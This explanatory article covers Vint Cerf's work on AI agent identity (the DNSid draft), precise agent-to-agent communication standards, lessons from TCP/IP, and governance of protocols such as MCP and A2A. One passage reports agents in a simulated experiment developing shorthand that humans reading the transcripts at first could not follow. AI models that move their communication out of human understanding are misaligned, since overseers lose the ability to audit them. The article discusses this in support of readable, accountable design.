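After leaving Google, Cerf became an adviser to a project that addresses the first of those requirements and part of the last. Domain Name Wire (2026) reported on 15 July that he had joined the advisory board of Innovation Labs, a division of the domain-name company Identity Digital. In an interview that The Next Web quotes, he told TechCrunch that he was drawn by the question of what authorities agents have, where those authorities come from and "who is accountable."

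The division's design, DNSid, uses the domain name system (DNS), the directory where computers look up the numerical address for a name such as example.com. Ihsanullah (2026) describes it in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's main standards body. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the task force has not adopted this one.

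Each agent gets a domain name, for example billing-agent.acme-corp.example. The company behind it publishes a short DNS text record that gives the company's own domain and links to cryptographic keys, a status page and a log. The company signs the record with its key. The agent has a separate key for signing its messages, and the log's first entry is signed with both keys, so a company can't claim an agent without the agent's key. Another firm that encounters the agent looks up the record, checks the signatures and the status, and sends a challenge that only the holder of the agent's key can sign.

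The separate keys limit the damage from a theft. A thief with the agent's key could impersonate the agent until the company revoked it, but could not forge the company's record. The log is needed because the DNS shows only who controls a name today. If the owner shuts down an agent that signed a financial report, an auditor can use the log months later to find out which company was responsible and which key was valid when the agent signed.

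Ihsanullah applies Cerf's rule technically by requiring the chain to end at a "real-world organization or person", never at another agent. But where a platform hosts agents for its users, DNSid names the platform as the accountable party and relies on the platform's internal records to identify the user. DNSid would therefore do little for the owner with 40 cartridges, who already knows which platform she used. The shop would gain more, because it could find out who is accountable for an order from an unfamiliar program.

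### Objections to naming agents

A name does not show that an agent is safe or honest. Ihsanullah says that DNSid does not monitor behaviour or judge whether the accountable party is trustworthy. Fraudulent websites have domain names and valid security certificates too. The best reply is that others can attach a reputation to a lasting name, and a shop can refuse agents that have no name. This works well against companies with a reputation to protect, but less well against a fraudster who buys a cheap domain and abandons it a week later. Shops could also distrust new names, but that would hurt honest newcomers.

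Registration also threatens privacy. Cerf told Battelle that anonymity "is not our friend" online, though he thinks it is useful and important in some conditions. He gave Fast Company the example of a license plate, which is meaningless to other drivers but lets the police, with authorisation, find the owner. DNSid follows this model. An agent can use a meaningless name, and finding the person behind it may require a legal process. The user's protection then depends on the courts where the registrar operates, and a dissident may have good reason to fear even a lawful order. Lookups can also reveal which agents deal with each other, and a public log can reveal when. Ihsanullah recommends encrypted lookups and minimal log entries, which reduce this exposure but don't eliminate it.

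A small developer would need a domain, two sets of keys, several web addresses and a log. The domain is cheap, but maintaining the rest takes skill and time. Participation is voluntary under the draft, but the history of email suggests that might not last. Ihsanullah modelled DNSid's records partly on DKIM and DMARC, which help mail services detect forged senders. Those were also voluntary until 2024, when Gmail and Yahoo began requiring them from bulk senders. If the largest shops and payment companies did the same for agents, developers could still decline to register, but they would have few places to trade. Hosting platforms could take over the technical work, as many email services already do, but developers would then depend on them.

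The sponsor has an obvious interest in the design. Identity Digital (2026) describes its portfolio of top-level domains, the endings such as .com, as the world's largest, and the registries that run these domains earn money when people register names. According to the draft, the design's governance and privacy are strongest when each agent has a separately registered domain, which is also how the most domains would be sold. Cerf himself once chaired ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names.

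Innovation Labs replies that the standard is open and that it will not hold the registration data itself. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source software, has also chosen the DNS for a rival scheme called Agent Name Service, which suggests that the choice has technical merit. However, Domain Name Wire notes that GoDaddy and other domain companies are also promoting the DNS for this purpose. Under the draft, a company with a thousand agents may name them all under a domain it already owns instead of buying new ones, but outsiders will then be able to tell that the agents belong together.

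## What the internet's history suggests for connecting and governing AI

DNSid would let a shop find out which company is responsible for an agent, but the shop's software and the agent would still need to be able to process each other's messages. Cerf thinks agents from different makers will need common standards for this, and he uses the internet as his example.

### How TCP/IP works

Cerf has long explained the internet with postcards. Suppose someone wants to send a friend a novel, but the post office accepts only postcards. She cuts up the pages and pastes each piece onto a card. Some cards will go missing and others will arrive out of order, so she numbers them all and keeps copies. Her friend puts the cards in order and sends back a card saying, for example, "I have everything up to number 420." That card may go missing too, so if she hears nothing for a while, she sends her copies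 again. He throws away any card whose number he already has.

On the internet, the cards are packets, which are small blocks of data. The Internet Protocol (IP) covers the addressing, and the networks along the way pass each packet on without guaranteeing delivery. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at the two ends and handles the numbering, acknowledgement and resending, so the networks in between can be quite unreliable. If one packet in 20 disappeared on each of ten successive links, only about 60% would arrive at the first attempt. But gaps in the numbering would show which ones were missing, and the sender could get everything through by sending each packet about 1.7 times on average.

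Tomé (2026), in *Vint Cerf on why TCP/IP was never patented*, recounts that Cerf and Kahn published the design as a single protocol in May 1974. Engineers later split it into two protocols, which became the core of the internet in 1983. The US Defense Department funded the work and wanted its allies to be able to use it. Cerf told Tomé that nobody could know who those allies would be in 25 years, so the designers decided "to simply open it up."

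TCP/IP had a rival, the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model, which divided networking into seven layers. The International Organization for Standardization developed it, and several governments, including the US government, backed it. In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in BLOG@CACM in September 2025, Cerf and Mallik Tatipamula wrote that TCP/IP won because it was lightweight, pragmatic and easy to deploy anywhere. It also had a head start, since universities were already running it while committees were still finishing OSI. Both standards were open, so openness alone can't explain why TCP/IP won.

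### What agents would have to share

Cerf was thinking about agents before the web existed. In the late 1980s he and Kahn explored "knowbots" (short for knowledge robots), pieces of code that would travel around the internet looking for information. A knowbot would arrive at a server called a knowbot hotel, copy itself if it needed to do several jobs at once, and return with the results. Engineers built modest prototypes.

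Cerf came back to the subject after a chance meeting with Jake Taylor of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), who had just taken charge of its AI Safety Institute Consortium. He then asked, in a column for *Communications of the ACM*, whether machine-learning systems would need a standard for exchanging information precisely. An LLM could already pass a calculation to mathematical software, or a command such as "tune to channel 7" to a household device. Those exchanges work because the receiving program accepts a limited set of exact commands. He suggested a mainly text-based format for exchanges between AI systems, because people could read it when something went wrong.

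His 2025 column, *Building Safer and Interoperable AI Systems*, starts from the question "What could possibly go wrong?" He found a partial answer in AILuminate, a tool from the industry group MLCommons that, as he describes it, sends a model many varied prompts and looks for inappropriate replies. He compares this with fuzzing, in which testers feed a program strange inputs to see whether it breaks. He could imagine a product-testing company such as UL Solutions offering the service, though he notes that grading the replies is the hard part. Such tests examine one model at a time, so two models could each pass and still misinterpret each other.

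At the Open Frontier conference on 30 June 2026, Cerf compared agents that talk in natural language to players of "telephone", the game in which a whispered message changes as it passes along a line. According to The News International, he said natural language was not precise enough for agents dealing with sophisticated or important matters. Cerf, who wears hearing aids, gives the example of asking for a glass of water and getting a flyswatter. His fellow panellists thought agents built on LLMs could simply talk to each other as people do.

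Some made-up figures show why the length of the line matters. If each handover keeps an instruction intact 95% of the time, the chance that it survives ten handovers is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

This is the same 60% as for the packets, but TCP can repair its losses because a missing number is easy to spot, whereas a distorted instruction looks like any other. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no later agent corrects them, which is pessimistic, since an agent may notice that an order makes no sense. Better models would also help. If each handover were 99% reliable, an instruction would survive ten handovers intact about 90% of the time, but it would survive fifty only about 60% of the time.

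Cerf suggests two remedies. The first is a controlled vocabulary, in which each term has one agreed meaning. If a person says on a Wednesday that she wants a hotel room "next Friday", she may mean in two days or in nine. If the vocabulary requires a date such as 2026-12-11, the hotel's agent doesn't have to guess which Friday she means. The second is a way to confirm intent. Before either side commits, the receiving agent sends back what it is about to do, much as a pilot reads back an instruction from air traffic control. The reply has to give the date, because repeating "next Friday" would confirm nothing. If confirmation caught and corrected four in five of the errors in the example above, each handover would be 99% reliable.

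The hotel booking can still go wrong at the start, when the woman's own agent has to turn "next Friday" into a date. If it picks the wrong date, even a perfect vocabulary would pass the mistake on. "Somewhere quiet" is harder to interpret because travellers mean different things by it. In the 1990s, researchers built formal languages for agents, such as KQML, that labelled each message as a request, a statement and so on. Few commercial products used them. Developers had to agree on the meaning of every term before their agents could do anything, a step that LLMs largely remove.

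The panellists make a good case for using ordinary language in open-ended tasks. Cerf makes a good case for exact terms when agents deal with money, dates, quantities and permissions, because a few such terms cover most of what matters and errors are serious. Agents can use both. An agent making a booking could put the date and price limit in fixed fields and request "somewhere quiet" in ordinary words.

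There is some evidence that agents misinterpret each other in practice. In SuperDataScience's *Connection Is Not Cognition* (2026), Vijoy Pandey of the network company Cisco describes agents that exchange valid messages without agreeing on what they mean. His team examined sessions from its own systems and from public records and found what it calls a cognitive failure in every one. Cisco develops software to correct such failures, and its definition is probably very broad if every session met it. The finding is therefore better evidence that the problem exists than of how serious it is.

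An experiment at Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York, points to a different problem. Agents placed in simulated towns there soon developed their own shorthand. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), the agents used the phrase "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times to warn that others would check the record of what they did. The agents seem to have had little trouble with the shorthand, but people who read the transcripts couldn't understand much of the conversation at first. Agents may therefore understand each other well enough in natural language and still leave an audit trail that a court can't follow, which is a reason to want the readable format that Cerf suggested.

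### Who should control the standards

Cerf and Tatipamula's post is mainly about control. They think AI is splitting into incompatible systems and that a handful of large technology companies control it. They say the internet avoided this because no company or government owned TCP/IP. They want "an 'IETF for AI'", modeled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes its standards for free. Anyone can take part, and its groups look for rough consensus instead of counting votes.

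They would add neutral registries for shared resources such as model identifiers and agent IDs. Someone has to ensure that no two agents have the same ID, and a company running the registry could refuse IDs to its competitors. On the internet, ICANN manages domain names and regional registries manage numerical addresses, and BLOG@CACM credits them with doing so openly and fairly across regions.

The internet's technical design supports the political lesson. Its designers kept the core simple and left the complex functions to the computers at the edges, so the inventor of the web didn't have to ask network operators to change anything. Cerf and Tatipamula want the same for AI, with many different agents on top of simple shared infrastructure instead of one central model that everyone must use.

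The history is more complicated than the post suggests. The Defense Department funded TCP/IP and made its own network switch to it in 1983, and the US government kept a supervisory role over the domain name system until 2016. The protocols started with the backing of a powerful customer, and the neutral institutions grew up around them. OSI came out of an official international process and largely failed. Neutral control is a good way to keep people's trust in a standard they already use, but an IETF for AI would also have to persuade companies to adopt its standards.

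### Where the comparison breaks down

TCP/IP only requires a network to carry packets, whatever they contain, and the network may lose some. This is why such different networks could join. A shared language for agents, however, has to define terms such as "order", "refund" and "permission", and companies and countries disagree about these. A closer precedent is electronic data interchange, the standard formats in which businesses have sent each other purchase orders and invoices for decades. It works, but industries had to develop many of their own versions, and setting up a new trading partner can take a lot of effort.

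The post also calls for an AI equivalent of TCP's retransmissions, including backup agents that take over when one fails. This would help when an agent crashes but would do much less about hallucinations, because resending works only if the sender has a correct copy and the receiver can tell that something is missing. When a chatbot states a false date, it has no correct copy to send, and nothing appears to be missing to the user.

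Asking several agents and taking the majority answer is a better idea. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. But if they were trained on much the same text and fail on the same questions, the majority is right only 90% of the time, and their agreement makes the wrong answers look more trustworthy.

Openness also had drawbacks. In Mail & Guardian's *Untangling the web* (2008), a journalist asked Cerf who was going to clean up an internet full of scammers and spammers. "It's every man for himself," he replied, adding that every machine had to defend itself because "The internet was designed that way." He later told the University of Virginia that the hardest thing about the online environment was working out who had done something. An IP address identifies a connection to the network, so the victim of a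 fraud may learn very little from it about the person using that connection. Cerf's support for DNSid is thus partly an attempt to give agents a form of identification that the internet's original design left out.

The same omission could easily happen again. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) warn that agents could end up with "interoperable protocols with no shared model of accountability." They want each agent's authority to be visible, limited and revocable. This is in tension with the other lesson from the internet, that newcomers should not need anyone's permission. A registry that can refuse IDs to fraudsters can also refuse them to small competitors, so its refusal rules and appeals process would matter a great deal.

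### MCP, A2A and the companies behind them

Agents already have common protocols, and large AI companies wrote the main ones. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. Google developed Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), an agent publishes an "agent card" that lists what it can do and how to contact it, and other agents can read the card and delegate tasks to it. A travel-booking agent might use MCP to check its user's calendar and A2A to ask a hotel's agent for a room.

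These protocols standardise a lot, but they aren't the language Cerf wants. An A2A message can contain ordinary text, so an agent could still send a valid request for a room "next Friday". In this respect A2A is more like TCP/IP than his controlled vocabulary, and current practice is closer to what his fellow panellists recommended.

Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation. MCP was one of its three launch projects in December 2025. A2A joined in August 2026, and by then more than 150 organisations backed it. *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, published by the Agentic AI Foundation, describes the latest version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, as a break with earlier ones, especially for large deployments. In October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 member organisations, including new member NIST.

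Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists at least seven protocol efforts besides MCP and A2A, three of which share the abbreviation ACP. David Mooter of the research firm Forrester told her this was "a land grab". One newcomer, Agentic Resource Discovery, helps agents find services and comes from employees of Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which services they find. For example, a hotel that never appears in the results loses the booking, even if its agent handles dates well.

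The groups compete less than their number suggests, because many work on different problems. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication than one might expect between the two bodies, which set many of the standards for the web and the internet. One IETF group is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, and another is working on cryptographic proof of identity for automated visitors to websites. These are narrower questions than Cerf and Tatipamula had in mind. The nearest thing to their neutral registry may be Agent Name Service, the DNS-based scheme that the Linux Foundation took on in November 2026. Its specification covers how to name and register agents and check their identities, but only eleven organisations supported it at launch.

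In September 2026 Dan Drollette, who interviewed Cerf for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, raised the objection that the largest AI companies are shaping these standards. Cerf answered that the companies compete with each other and that anyone can download and run open models. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that one company will own the best model, but a weaker one on protocols, because companies can compete fiercely over models while agreeing on rules that suit them all. A developer who downloads a free model still has to make it work with MCP if that is what her customers' software uses. Cerf had also signed the 2025 post, which described AI as controlled by a few big companies, while he was a vice president of one of them.

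The foundation offers a better answer than open models do. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced projects from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the Chinese company Alibaba, and promised shared standards "with no single company controlling the outcome". Anthropic alone can no longer close MCP or charge for it. But MCP's lead maintainer still works at Anthropic, and companies that can pay engineers to write standards full-time will have more influence than those that can't. Large network companies have the same advantage at the IETF, so Cerf's model has the same fault as the foundation that imitates it. If the specification stays open, small companies do have a protection that a vote would not give them. When large members change the specification to suit themselves, others can keep using the old version, provided that enough of the agents they deal with do the same.
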